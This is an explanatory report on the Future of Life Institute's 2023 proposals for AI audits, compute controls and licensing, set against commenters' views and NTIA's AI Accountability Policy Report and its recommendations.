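# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 Comments to the NTIA on AI Accountability

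## The NTIA inquiry and what FLI submitted

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the agency within the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. On 13 April 2023 it issued a Request for Comment (RFC), a public notice asking how to hold companies accountable for the artificial intelligence they build and use. It received more than 1,400 replies and published its conclusions in a report on 27 March 2024. In the weeks around the RFC, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, was pressing governments for outside audits of AI systems, controls on computing power and legal liability for harm.

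A search found neither the text of FLI's comment to NTIA nor confirmation that FLI filed one, and the docket's index of commenters was not available. The comment's date, signatories, length and wording are therefore unknown, as are the systems it covered and the risks it cited. Every FLI proposal described below comes from another document, which is identified by name and date.

### What NTIA asked, and who answered

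NTIA can study a problem and recommend a policy, but it has no power to license AI developers, order audits or fine anyone. Most of its work concerns broadband and radio spectrum. Critics at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, joined by several free-market think tanks, reminded NTIA in the *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that it is not a regulator and has limited authority. A binding rule on AI has to come from Congress or from an agency that already holds the relevant powers, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices and the Federal Trade Commission does for deceptive claims about products.

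NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked the public about voluntary and compulsory measures that would give people outside a company good reason to believe that its AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". NTIA calls this AI assurance. The request asked what accountability tools already existed, what was missing and what stood in the way. It also asked which goals of trustworthy AI might be unsuited to standards, and how supposed accountability measures might hide risks, which is a reasonable concern about any audit that a company pays for and passes.

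In its early 2023 inquiry, NTIA cited as examples the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms; the draft EU AI Act, which would require checks on certain high-risk tools before deployment; and a New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. It defined AI broadly, combining the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concept of a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions with any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. The Center for Growth and Opportunity objected to that breadth and complained that NTIA had paid too little attention to society's existing accountability mechanisms. The inquiry covered both hiring filters and the largest language models, whereas FLI's campaign that spring was about the most powerful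 models.

Comments were due on 12 June 2023 according to the Federal Register, although the copy NTIA (2023) posted on its own site gave 10 June. On 16 June, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the web edition of the final report, gives the total as "over 1,440", with about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from institutions.

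The institutions that commented included AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as the US Chamber of Commerce and the software trade group BSA. Comments also came from the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, and from civil liberties groups, academics, makers of auditing software and a joint group of twenty-three state and territory attorneys general. Senator Dick Durbin submitted his own comment.

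Participants in the inquiry used some terms differently, so this report defines them as follows. A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model, uses it in a particular setting. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. An independent audit is an evaluation by an outside party against either the developer's own claims or an external standard. NTIA reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations and calls a company's review of itself a self-assessment. Certification is a formal finding that a system or organisation meets a stated standard. Licensing makes an activity, such as training or releasing a model, unlawful without prior permission from an authority. Liability is the legal responsibility to compensate people whom a system harms.

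### FLI in the spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described itself in a 2024 filing to NIST, *FLI Response to NIST*, as an independent nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks and steer transformative technologies towards benefiting humanity, with a particular focus on AI. Its president and co-founder is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

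FLI became widely known through the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, cited the letter in a footnote to its comment on NTIA's RFC.

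A pause leaves open what governments should do while it lasts. FLI's answer, dated 12 April 2023, was the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023), a policy paper with seven recommendations:

- require robust third-party auditing and certification for specific AI systems
- regulate organisations' access to computational power
- set up capable AI agencies at national level
- establish liability for harm that AI causes
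- prevent and track leaks of AI models
- expand funding for technical research on AI safety
- develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations

The Future of Life Institute's list begins with audits, which it supported with a statement from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. Bengio wanted better ways to audit the very large systems the letter was about and "verify that they are safe for the public". The list has a heading for liability but none for licensing. The item closest to licensing is the control on computing power, because a developer who cannot get enough chips cannot train a very large model, so whoever controls access to the chips has nearly the power to decide who may train one.

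This paper is good evidence of what FLI wanted in April 2023, and it probably reflects the general outlook of the missing comment. But it is weak evidence of what FLI told NTIA in June, because FLI published it one day before the RFC appeared in the Federal Register. It does not answer NTIA's 34 questions, and over the next two months FLI could have dropped some of the seven proposals, sharpened others or added new ones.

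Later statements show that FLI's position, or at least its emphasis, did change. In the Future of Life Institute's *Oversight of AI Principles for Regulation Statement* (2023), dated 25 July, executive director Anthony Aguirre said that the federal government "should have the capability to implement such a pause". A standing federal power to halt development is a stronger demand than any of the seven headings from April. In support, Aguirre cited polling in which nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted government to regulate AI somewhat or heavily. The *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023), dated 24 October, gave US senators five further recommendations. Both statements came after NTIA's deadline, so they cannot fill the gap either.

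It is plausible that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) filed comments with the NTIA. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) mentions contributions to "many policy documents and responses" that year, and the NIST filing shows that FLI answers federal requests of this kind, but neither document proves that it responded to this one.

### NTIA's final report

NTIA organized its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* around what it called the AI accountability chain, which runs from a system or model through information and evaluation to consequences. Information means disclosures, documentation and outside access to the system. Evaluation means audits, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and other tests. Consequences come from courts, regulators and the market.

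The links depend on one another. Someone unlawfully rejected by a hiring algorithm may have a good legal claim, but will never bring it unless they learn, through disclosure, that an algorithm was involved. They will also struggle to win without some evidence of how the algorithm behaves, which an audit can provide. Regulators have much the same problem with systems whose workings they cannot see. For the market, NTIA drew a comparison with the federal ENERGY STAR label, which lets shoppers choose an efficient refrigerator without testing it.

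NTIA's report focused mostly on information and evaluation, which NTIA called "accountability inputs". NTIA covered consequences only briefly and said that how liability for AI should work was largely beyond the report's scope. This limits how fully the report can be compared with FLI's position, because FLI's April list included both liability and audits as measures for governments to enact.

NTIA also examined how accountability works in financial auditing, human rights and environmental reporting, medical device regulation, and cybersecurity. It concluded, "Some AI accountability measures should be required, pegged to risk", and recommended that future federal policy not rely entirely on voluntary best practice.

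Its eight recommendations fall under guidance, support and regulatory requirements. Under guidance, federal agencies should:

- work with stakeholders on guidelines for AI audits and for auditors
- improve the standard information that companies disclose about AI systems, along the lines of nutrition labels
- make recommendations on how existing liability rules apply to AI, and supplement those rules where needed

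Under support, they should:

- invest in staff, technical infrastructure, tools for access to AI systems and work on international standards
- conduct and fund research on testing AI, on giving evaluators safe access to it, and on tracing where content came from

Under regulatory requirements, the government should:

- require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems and classes of model, as needed
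- strengthen its capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across sectors
- make its suppliers, contractors and grantees adopt sound practices for governing and checking the AI they use in government work

NTIA considers a system high-risk if it is deemed to pose a high risk of harming people's rights or safety, which depends on where and how it is used. According to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024), NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that high risk would look different from one sector to another. FLI's letter had instead drawn the line by capability, at systems more powerful than GPT-4, whatever their use. NTIA left some room for that approach, since it wanted the government's cross-sector capacity to cover foundation models as well.

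Several of NTIA's eight recommendations resemble FLI's seven, and both lists include audits, liability, research funding and the tracing of AI-generated content. FLI and NTIA differed on computing power. FLI wanted governments to regulate access to it, while NTIA wanted researchers and businesses to have more of it, out of concern that the largest companies and a few elite universities held most of it. The two aims can coexist, since auditing a model takes far less computing power than training a very large one, but NTIA did not ask for the regulation FLI wanted.

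NTIA did not cite FLI anywhere in the report. Two organisations with similar names appear in the footnotes, but they are separate from FLI and had no part in its campaign. NTIA quoted The Future Society on the liability of auditors and cited the Future of Privacy Forum on who should take part in setting standards.

The lack of a citation to FLI is weak evidence that NTIA disregarded its comment, because the report's footnotes mostly give examples of commenters who held a view. NTIA did cite the Center for AI Safety, SaferAI and the Campaign for AI Safety, which share FLI's concern about extreme risks from advanced AI. It also acknowledged strong support from some commenters for licensing high-risk foundation models, though it kept some distance by describing the dangers behind that proposal as "alleged catastrophic risks". Where NTIA and FLI agree, it is safest not to assume that FLI influenced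 NTIA, since nothing in the report traces a recommendation back to FLI.

### The executive order and its revocation

In October 2023, between the close of comments and NTIA's final report, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. NTIA presented its recommendations as a natural follow-on to the order and drew on it in several places, including for its definition of red-teaming. It also asked Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, which the National Science Foundation had already launched as a pilot, as the order instructed.

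President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated goal and told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. NTIA's report was never binding, so it did not need to be repealed, but most of its recommendations were addressed to federal agencies, which now had different instructions.

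## Independent audits of powerful AI systems

Outside audits come first on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) April 2023 list, but the heading doesn't specify who would carry them out or what would happen to a company that failed one. The fullest version of the proposal is in FLI's *AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), a memo suggesting changes to a Senate bill of the same name.

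The memo is separate from FLI's comment to NTIA, and its date, 16 May 2023, is almost certainly wrong. Senator John Thune did not introduce the bill until November 2023. The memo also cites a consensus draft of the EU AI Act with fines of 1.5% to 7% of turnover, which European negotiators settled only that December, and FLI's website keeps the file in a folder for May 2024. The year is probably a typo for 2024. If so, the memo shows what FLI wanted shortly after NTIA's final report came out and cannot have influenced it.

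### What FLI asked for

Thune's bill covers "critical-impact" AI systems, meaning those that make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in three areas: collecting biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, and criminal justice. Organisations that deploy these systems would have to assess their risks at least 30 days before release and at least every two years afterwards, and report to the Secretary of Commerce. An advisory committee would recommend standards for testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and organisations would then certify their own compliance.

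The Future of Life Institute objected most to self-certification, which it called "woefully insufficient" as a long-term solution. It wanted an outside party to check each organisation against the same standards. FLI argued that nobody relies on self-certification for aircraft, but the Federal Aviation Administration delegates much certification work to manufacturers' own employees. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes made that arrangement notorious, which if anything supports FLI's case.

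FLI also proposed extending the bill to every general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4, whatever its intended use, because such systems can turn out to have abilities nobody trained them for. Most current models, including many that anyone can download, have long been more capable than GPT-4, so this rule would now cover a very large number of systems. FLI objected to the bill's definition of significant risk, which requires harm to be severe, intense, probable and long-lasting all at once. It wanted any one of those features to suffice, because a failure in the software that manages a power grid, for example, may be unlikely and still catastrophic.

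The bill puts its duties on deployers. FLI wanted developers covered too, because they know how they trained the system and usually have more money. A small company that deploys someone else's model could then reuse the developer's assessment and avoid most of the cost of doing its own.

The bill lets companies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. FLI pointed out that most of the important information about an AI system fits one of those descriptions, and that the Secretary would have no way of noticing what was missing. It wanted companies to hand over any information needed for the assessment, and the Secretary to keep it confidential. This proposal covers what the government may see, but FLI did not say what an auditor could do with the model itself, such as retrain it or inspect its internals.

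FLI wanted failure to have consequences. Under its proposal, the Secretary could block the release of a system that posed an unacceptable risk, whereas the bill allows this only for an intentional violation, which is very hard to prove. FLI would also have removed a 15-day grace period for fixing violations after a warning, since a company could save money by waiting for the warning. It also wanted fines to scale with revenue. The bill caps them at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever is greater, and FLI calculated that $300,000 was 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue. Applied to the same revenue, the European percentages would give a maximum fine of between $3 billion and $15 billion.

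FLI did not say who would choose auditors, who would pay them, or who would judge their competence. Many objections to audits concern these points.

### What counts as an audit

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2023) told NTIA that people in the field use "audit" and "impact assessment" with little agreement on what either involves. In finance, "audit" has a settled meaning. An independent, certified firm examines a company against rules written by a standard-setting body. AI had no such rules or certified firms in 2023.

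The differences matter because a company can truthfully say it "tested" a model after doing any of several things. Staff who conduct internal assessments have the best access and can fix what they find, but they report to managers who want to release the model. In red-teaming, a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers lacked time or skill. Outsiders conduct audits, and NTIA expected the criteria to be transparent. A certificate provides no more assurance than the evaluation it is based on.

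Auditors also need something to audit against, and one option is the company's own claims. Trail of Bits (2023), a security firm that audits software, tied accountability to the claims a developer makes, and NTIA cited it as preferring verifiable claims to accepted benchmarks. NTIA saw practical advantages in this approach, because such an audit tends to produce a yes or a no and consumer protection law already punishes false claims. The weakness is that the company chooses what gets tested. A developer who advertises a model only as a good coding assistant would pass without anyone checking whether the model can hack into a bank.

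FLI wanted an outside standard, which closes that gap. NTIA wanted both an outside standard and claim-checking, with claim-checking as the minimum. NTIA's longer list for auditors includes whether the system keeps risk to an acceptable level for everyone affected, whether the training data is of adequate quality, and whether someone with real authority who wasn't directly involved in building the system reviewed it internally.

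### Whether outside audits would work

The case for compulsory outside audits holds only if developers have reason to play down risk, outsiders can find what developers miss or hide, and the findings change what companies do.

Few commenters disputed that developers have an incentive to play down risk. The engineers' association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". The Future of Life Institute also cited the profit motive, and added that developers had previously failed to predict what their systems could do. This second point is a separate argument, because it applies even to honest developers, and it supports outside audits only if outsiders would predict a system's capabilities better.

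The best counterargument is that outside scrutiny can make internal scrutiny worse. The trade group BSA warned NTIA that companies would make their internal assessments less thorough if they had to publish them. NTIA largely accepted this, but concluded that companies should keep doing candid internal assessments while outsiders do separate ones. The Center for Growth and Opportunity wanted NTIA to identify any sustained market failure before the government acted. Buyers can punish a vendor whose hiring tool does not work, but it is harder to see how they would punish a developer for a rare catastrophe that falls mostly on other people.

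It is much less certain that outsiders can find the problems, and a large part of the difficulty is access. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became the separate organisation METR, gave NTIA the most demanding account of what auditors need. ARC argued that testing a model only under the terms of its intended deployment is not enough, because someone may steal the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and attach any tools they like. Auditors therefore need the resources to simulate a thief's level of access, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). As a precedent, ARC cited the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

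NTIA agreed that the right level of access depends on the question. An auditor who suspects a lending model of discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs, while one who wants to know how much harm a malicious user could do with a large language model may need far more. Auditors with deeper access can leak trade secrets, weaken controls against misuse or expose personal data, and researchers who probe a system without permission risk a lawsuit. NTIA suggested vetting researchers and giving them controlled interfaces. ARC proposed that a laboratory that could not grant access safely should say publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests, and what it would do if it found them. This is useful, but it is an internal assessment with better disclosure and should not be called an audit.

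Even with full access, auditors need standards. NTIA noted that the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard. FLI thought three years was enough to write the standards and design an independent way of checking them, but at that pace publishing the standards alone would take about three years. Cost is a smaller problem, though by NTIA's count a reader would pay more than $1,700 for the standards that commenters cited from two of the main bodies.

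Technical bodies prefer to write standards that describe how to measure a risk without saying how much risk is acceptable. A company can therefore follow such a standard perfectly and still release something dangerous. NTIA said that setting a threshold requires separate law or regulation. FLI's phrase "unacceptable risk" does not set one either.

There is also a shortage of qualified auditors. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, in which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave their own views, focused on foundation models. NTIA quoted the researchers as saying that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced ones. Anthropic told NTIA that red-teaming talent was mostly inside private laboratories. Auditors with the right skills will therefore often have worked for the company they are auditing, or hope to work there. Georgetown's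 Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed barring auditors from industry jobs for some years, which would protect their independence but worsen the shortage.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argued that developers behave better when they must report results to a third party, because technologists do not want to show bad work. That seems plausible for a conscientious team, but the incentive is weak for a company racing a competitor to market, and it fails if the company can pick a lenient third party.

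Commenters worried that auditors would be too lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned NTIA that companies may avoid hiring rigorous auditors. Mozilla worried about "audit-washing", the use of a weak audit to make a system look safer than it is. Ellen Goodman, the principal author of NTIA's report, had coined that term with Julia Trehu in a 2023 article. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses auditor independence by considering what other services an auditor sold the company in the previous twelve months. Some commenters wanted to adopt the independence rules of US financial auditing, and the research institute Data & Society suggested that someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit.

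Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, went further and argued that rules built mainly on auditing strengthen big companies and burden small ones. *AI Regulation*, a study on a Stanford website, raises much the same problems. Its headings include unclear criteria and auditor independence, and one describes auditing as "Effective but Expensive".

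FLI's proposed power to block a system's release partly addresses this problem, because a bad finding would have a consequence. But it also makes a good finding more important, which makes a friendly auditor more valuable. Without a rule on who hires and pays auditors, FLI's proposal is vulnerable to the failure that the Center for Democracy and Technology described.

### Compulsory or voluntary

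Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, either through NIST or by giving researchers access, while the AFL-CIO wanted mandatory audits. The AFL-CIO told NTIA that certifications generally show only that a product followed promised guidelines, typically written by the developer or its industry. FLI's proposal is closer to Anthropic's in timing and to the AFL-CIO's in form.

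Several other commenters were on the same side:

- CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life.
- Consumer Reports wanted rigorous independent testing of high-risk AI, and outright bans on technologies too risky to deploy.
- The GovAI researchers wanted developers of foundation models to undergo outside audits of both the model and the company's governance, before and after deployment.
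- The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023) held that designers and deployers must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) expressed "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit because the field still needed more research, standards, practitioners and economies of scale. According to NTIA, it also put the price of an audit in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. That price would hurt a small firm with a hiring tool but is negligible for the developers FLI had in mind. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, wanted government to encourage self-assessment and not impose a uniform requirement for outside assessments.

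OpenAI's position is harder to classify because NTIA cited it as favouring voluntary commitments on testing before deployment, and also as supporting licences for the most capable future models. These positions are compatible if OpenAI thought its current models did not need compulsory checks but much stronger ones would.

Much of this disagreement is about when to require audits. The Chamber's objections describe an immature market for auditors, which may not mature while nobody has to buy an audit. One commenter told NTIA that companies have little incentive to commission outside audits unless the law or a customer demands them. If so, waiting for enough auditors before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely.

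### What NTIA recommended

NTIA wrote that companies that release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy way. It thought audits were "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model", but recommended requiring them only "as needed".

NTIA conceded that the government might not yet be able to require audits of all high-risk systems, because there were too few competent auditors, and that some requirements might have to start late. It also argued that requirements would make the supply of auditors grow faster, which is the best reply to the Chamber. FLI would have welcomed NTIA's further point that making companies substantiate their claims before release would slow releases slightly and give oversight time to catch up.

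To increase the supply of auditors, NTIA wanted the federal government to provide test data and computing power, support red-teaming with prizes and bounties, train auditors, and hire experts who could conduct and review evaluations. It asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the government had just set up within NIST. Federal evaluators would step in when private auditors gave inadequate assurance. This addresses auditor capture better than anything in FLI's memo, because a company cannot switch to a more lenient government.

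NTIA recommended audit guidelines, which would probably come with a certification scheme for auditors. It said auditors should disclose their methods and how they judge their own independence until agreed standards exist. It also warned that if credentials are too hard to get, they will further reduce the small number of people able to do the work.

Alan Davidson, NTIA's head, said that building a well-functioning auditing system could take years and would need a workforce large enough for auditors to be independent, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

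NTIA and FLI agreed that outside audits should be compulsory but differed on most of the details. FLI wanted to choose which systems to audit by their capability, and NTIA mostly by their use, though NTIA accepted that very capable models might deserve extra scrutiny. FLI wanted an independent check within about three years, while NTIA set no date. FLI named an official who could stop a release after a bad assessment, whereas NTIA suggested that a government body might review and certify some high-risk systems before release, and left the design for later. NTIA did far more work than FLI on who the auditors are and how to keep them honest.

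The Future of Life Institute returned to the subject in *Turning Vision into Action*, its June 2024 response to a Senate plan for AI policy. The first chapter after the introduction covers artificial general intelligence and the testing of advanced general-purpose systems.

### Audits since the report

The two best-known state laws on frontier AI stop short of what FLI wanted. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to the Californian law, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Laws passed since then may go further.

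Some developers have gone further than these laws demand. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let METR test their models.

These tests only partly meet NTIA's definition of an audit. METR is an outside party, but it measures what a model can do and does not grade the company against an agreed standard. The developer also decides whether to cooperate and how much to show METR.

A developer may have sound reasons for keeping some evidence out of a published assessment. Readers must then take the assessor's word for the finding, although NTIA had wanted auditors to show their work. Under a possible compromise in FLI's memo, the company gives the sensitive evidence to the Secretary of Commerce in confidence, and an official who has seen all of it decides what to do.

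## Licensing before training or release

In its memo on the Thune bill, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed giving the Secretary of Commerce a veto, so a company could release its system unless the Secretary blocked it. A licensing rule would instead make the company wait for an authority's approval. FLI asked for this stronger rule in two documents from October 2023, about four months after NTIA stopped taking comments.

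### What FLI wanted licensed

*AI Licensing for a Better Future* is a letter to congressional leaders, dated 25 October 2023, from the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI. The two groups supported a tiered federal licensing system like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed the month before. The system would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI (systems built for a particular task), with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A developer could deploy an advanced system only after showing that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks.

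In a statement to senators dated a day earlier, Tegmark made much the same demand in more detail. He wanted licences to limit the publication of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy and run the model. Developers would also have to report problems for as long as the system was in use, as drug companies do with side effects.

FLI's position on licences for training is less clear. Tegmark asked for licences "before deployment", but he also said that nobody should get a licence to develop "uncontrollable AI", meaning systems far beyond human ability at nearly everything, until protocols existed to keep them in check. This implies that developers would need permission to build such a system. He probably wanted a licence to release most powerful systems and a temporary ban on building the most extreme ones. He asked only for registration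 of computing power, which is milder than the control on access in FLI's April paper.

Neither document sets a numerical threshold for the licensing requirement. FLI's most specific threshold is "more capable than GPT-4", from the memo on the Thune bill.

The letter proposed a new federal body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to run the system. That agency is an odd model for licensing because American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and the agency mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Tegmark's examples, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), are much better models because both approve products before the public uses them.

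### Licences, certificates, registration and reporting

Several of the proposals NTIA received would have a developer tell the government about a model before its release, but they differ in whether the developer may go ahead without approval.

| Instrument | What the developer does | Can it go ahead without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Satisfies an authority that it meets the conditions | No |
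| Voluntary certificate | Passes an outside check against a standard | Yes, but without the certificate |
| Registration | Enters itself, its hardware or its training run on an official list | Yes |
| Duty to report | Gives officials specified information | Yes |

A certificate becomes a licence when the law requires it before release. NTIA likewise described licensing as a form of mandatory pre-release certification.

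By that test, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was proposing a licence. It wanted developers of powerful systems to obtain certification of their information security, safety culture and technical safety before release. Its *AI Safety Newsletter* described two possible stages of licensing. Before training, a company might have to secure its systems against theft and adopt plans for gradual deployment and for handling incidents. After training, it might have to prove the model safe, as a drug company does for the FDA.

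Microsoft's plan was broader in that it would license infrastructure providers as well as foundation models. Its May 2023 blueprint, which NTIA quoted, listed advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments that look for dangerous capabilities, testing by internal and external experts, and several checkpoints along the way. Microsoft wanted a new regulator to run the scheme. OpenAI suggested that a developer could need a licence for a model likely to prove more capable than models "previously shown to be safe", a threshold that would change over time.

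Anthropic asked for less. It suggested that developers confidentially tell regulators about large training runs, which would warn the government that a powerful model was coming but give it no power to stop one. The Center for AI Safety also reported Anthropic's suggestion that government could rely on outside auditors if it would rather not license models itself, and compared them to the credit rating agencies that financial regulators rely on. That precedent is not reassuring, because before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings.

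### The case for asking first

The best argument for prior permission is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Tegmark called publishing a model's weights "an irreversible act". A regulator can order a company to shut down a chatbot running on the company's servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an audit that finds a dangerous capability a month after their release is of little use.

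Theft creates the same problem earlier, because someone can steal a model before its developer decides whether to release it, and this is a reason to check security before training. SaferAI went further and told NTIA that most risk assessment should happen before training starts, because general-purpose systems can be dangerous during training and are extremely costly to train. The cost matters because a company that has already spent heavily on a model will push hard to release it.

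Tegmark also argued that regulation protects innovation, citing the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his account, poor oversight led to the partial meltdown, and the public reaction then kept new American nuclear plants from being authorised for over 30 years. But Three Mile Island had a federal licence. Tegmark noted that engineers at the reactor's supplier had found the design flaw beforehand and that the company had failed to tell its customers, so a duty to report might have helped more than another licence.

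### Thresholds and incumbents

Any threshold will put similar models on opposite sides of a line. President Biden's executive order, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes

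6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is over the line. If the developer cuts the training data by a fifth, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25 and the model escapes, although it would probably be only slightly weaker.

This fault is tolerable, since speed limits have it too. A worse problem is that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better methods get more capability from the same amount of computing power. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, so a licence to train has to rely on computing power or a forecast. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute said that licensing must be "precisely scoped" and that the rules should be designed with agility in mind, but they left the scoping to Congress.

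FLI did not want to license all AI, so some of the objections to broad definitions do not apply to its proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) complained that NTIA's notice defined AI too broadly, and NTIA cited a warning from Trail of Bits that a general AI licence would impede the use of ordinary software. In *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Samuel Hammond (2023), an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, wanted to reserve licensing and outside audits for the most powerful systems, with GPT-4 as the benchmark.

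The objection about competition is harder to dismiss. Engine, which lobbies for startups, told NTIA that mandatory licensing would probably create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. The AI company Generally Intelligent said that licensing "at this stage" would make it much harder for new firms to develop AI, and that other policies could achieve the same goals. The objection is stronger because Microsoft and OpenAI, two of the companies best able to afford a licence, were asking for licensing.

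The Center for AI Safety replied that startups and open-source developers would probably be unaffected, because the proposals then covered only a handful of frontier systems such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. That was a fair answer in June 2023, but it fails if the threshold stays at GPT-4's level while ordinary models surpass it. It also fails for Tegmark's version, because limits on publishing weights would directly restrict any open-source developer who reached the frontier.

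FLI did not directly address the concern about incumbents. Tegmark pointed out that the United States has both the FDA and the world's leading pharmaceutical industry, which suggests that licensing does not have to ruin an industry. The example offers little evidence about how small firms would fare, and small pharmaceutical firms often sell their drugs to large companies that can pay for the final trials.

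ICLE raised the more practical concern that a developer might need permission even to correct errors in a product already on the market. Requiring a licence for every update could delay safety fixes. FLI did not say whether an updated model would need a new licence, and any workable scheme would have to settle this.

### Capability or use

Many of NTIA's commenters opposed regulating the model at all. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that regulators should focus on operators, the parties that deploy an algorithm, because operators make the most important decisions about how it affects society. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the context of deployment "critical for determining risk" and wanted policy to build on existing laws. The Center for Growth and Opportunity took a similar view.

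Tegmark conceded that existing regulators might need only minor changes to handle narrow AI in finance, healthcare, education and employment. He argued for a new authority for general-purpose systems because they fall under many regulators at once and have abilities that none of those regulators had planned for.

To see the difference, suppose the developer of the trillion-weight model above offers it for general use, and three customers buy access. A school uses it to summarise meetings, an employer uses it to reject job applicants, and a medical company builds it into software that reads chest X-rays.

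FLI's rule would require the developer to get a licence before the school, the employer or the medical company could use the model, because the model is general-purpose and highly capable. Under NTIA's approach, the scrutiny needed depends mainly on how each customer uses it. The school's use is low-risk, but the employer's affects people's rights and the medical company's affects their safety, so those two might need an independent evaluation. The medical company's X-ray software would probably need the FDA's permission anyway, under laws much older than the RFC.

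FLI's rule makes the school wait for a check that has little to do with summarising meetings. NTIA's approach is weaker when someone uses the model for something other than its declared purpose. The joint letter cited reports that users could trick GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, which no customer would declare as an intended use. And if the developer publishes the weights, it has no customers to assess and can't know who will use the model.

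The two approaches differ much less on narrow systems. Under NTIA's approach, a small model built only to screen job applicants could be high-risk, and FLI's letter would cover it too if Congress counted hiring as a high-risk use.

The letter's other example was AI intended for drug discovery, which it said people could repurpose to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. A rule based on use could miss this danger because the declared use was benign. A rule based on general capability would also miss it, since the system was far less capable in general than GPT-4.

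### How far NTIA went

NTIA mentioned licensing but did not recommend it as a general policy. In outlining the report, it referred to requirements for independent evaluation and "pre-release certification (or licensing) in some cases". It thought mandatory certification of every AI system was impractical, and said the benefits of requiring proof in advance had to be balanced against keeping market entry easy.

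NTIA did accept that obligations should rise with both a system's risk and its capabilities. Officials could therefore treat the trillion-weight model as high-risk in itself, and NTIA's recommendation on audits covers "model classes" as well as systems. But NTIA did not say how capable a model would have to be to count as high-risk.

NTIA came closest to describing a licensing system when it discussed drug and device regulation. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Most Class I devices are exempt from review before sale, but manufacturers must notify the FDA before selling most Class II devices and get its approval before selling most Class III devices. One commenter wanted AI to be regulated similarly, with the strictest controls on the riskiest products.

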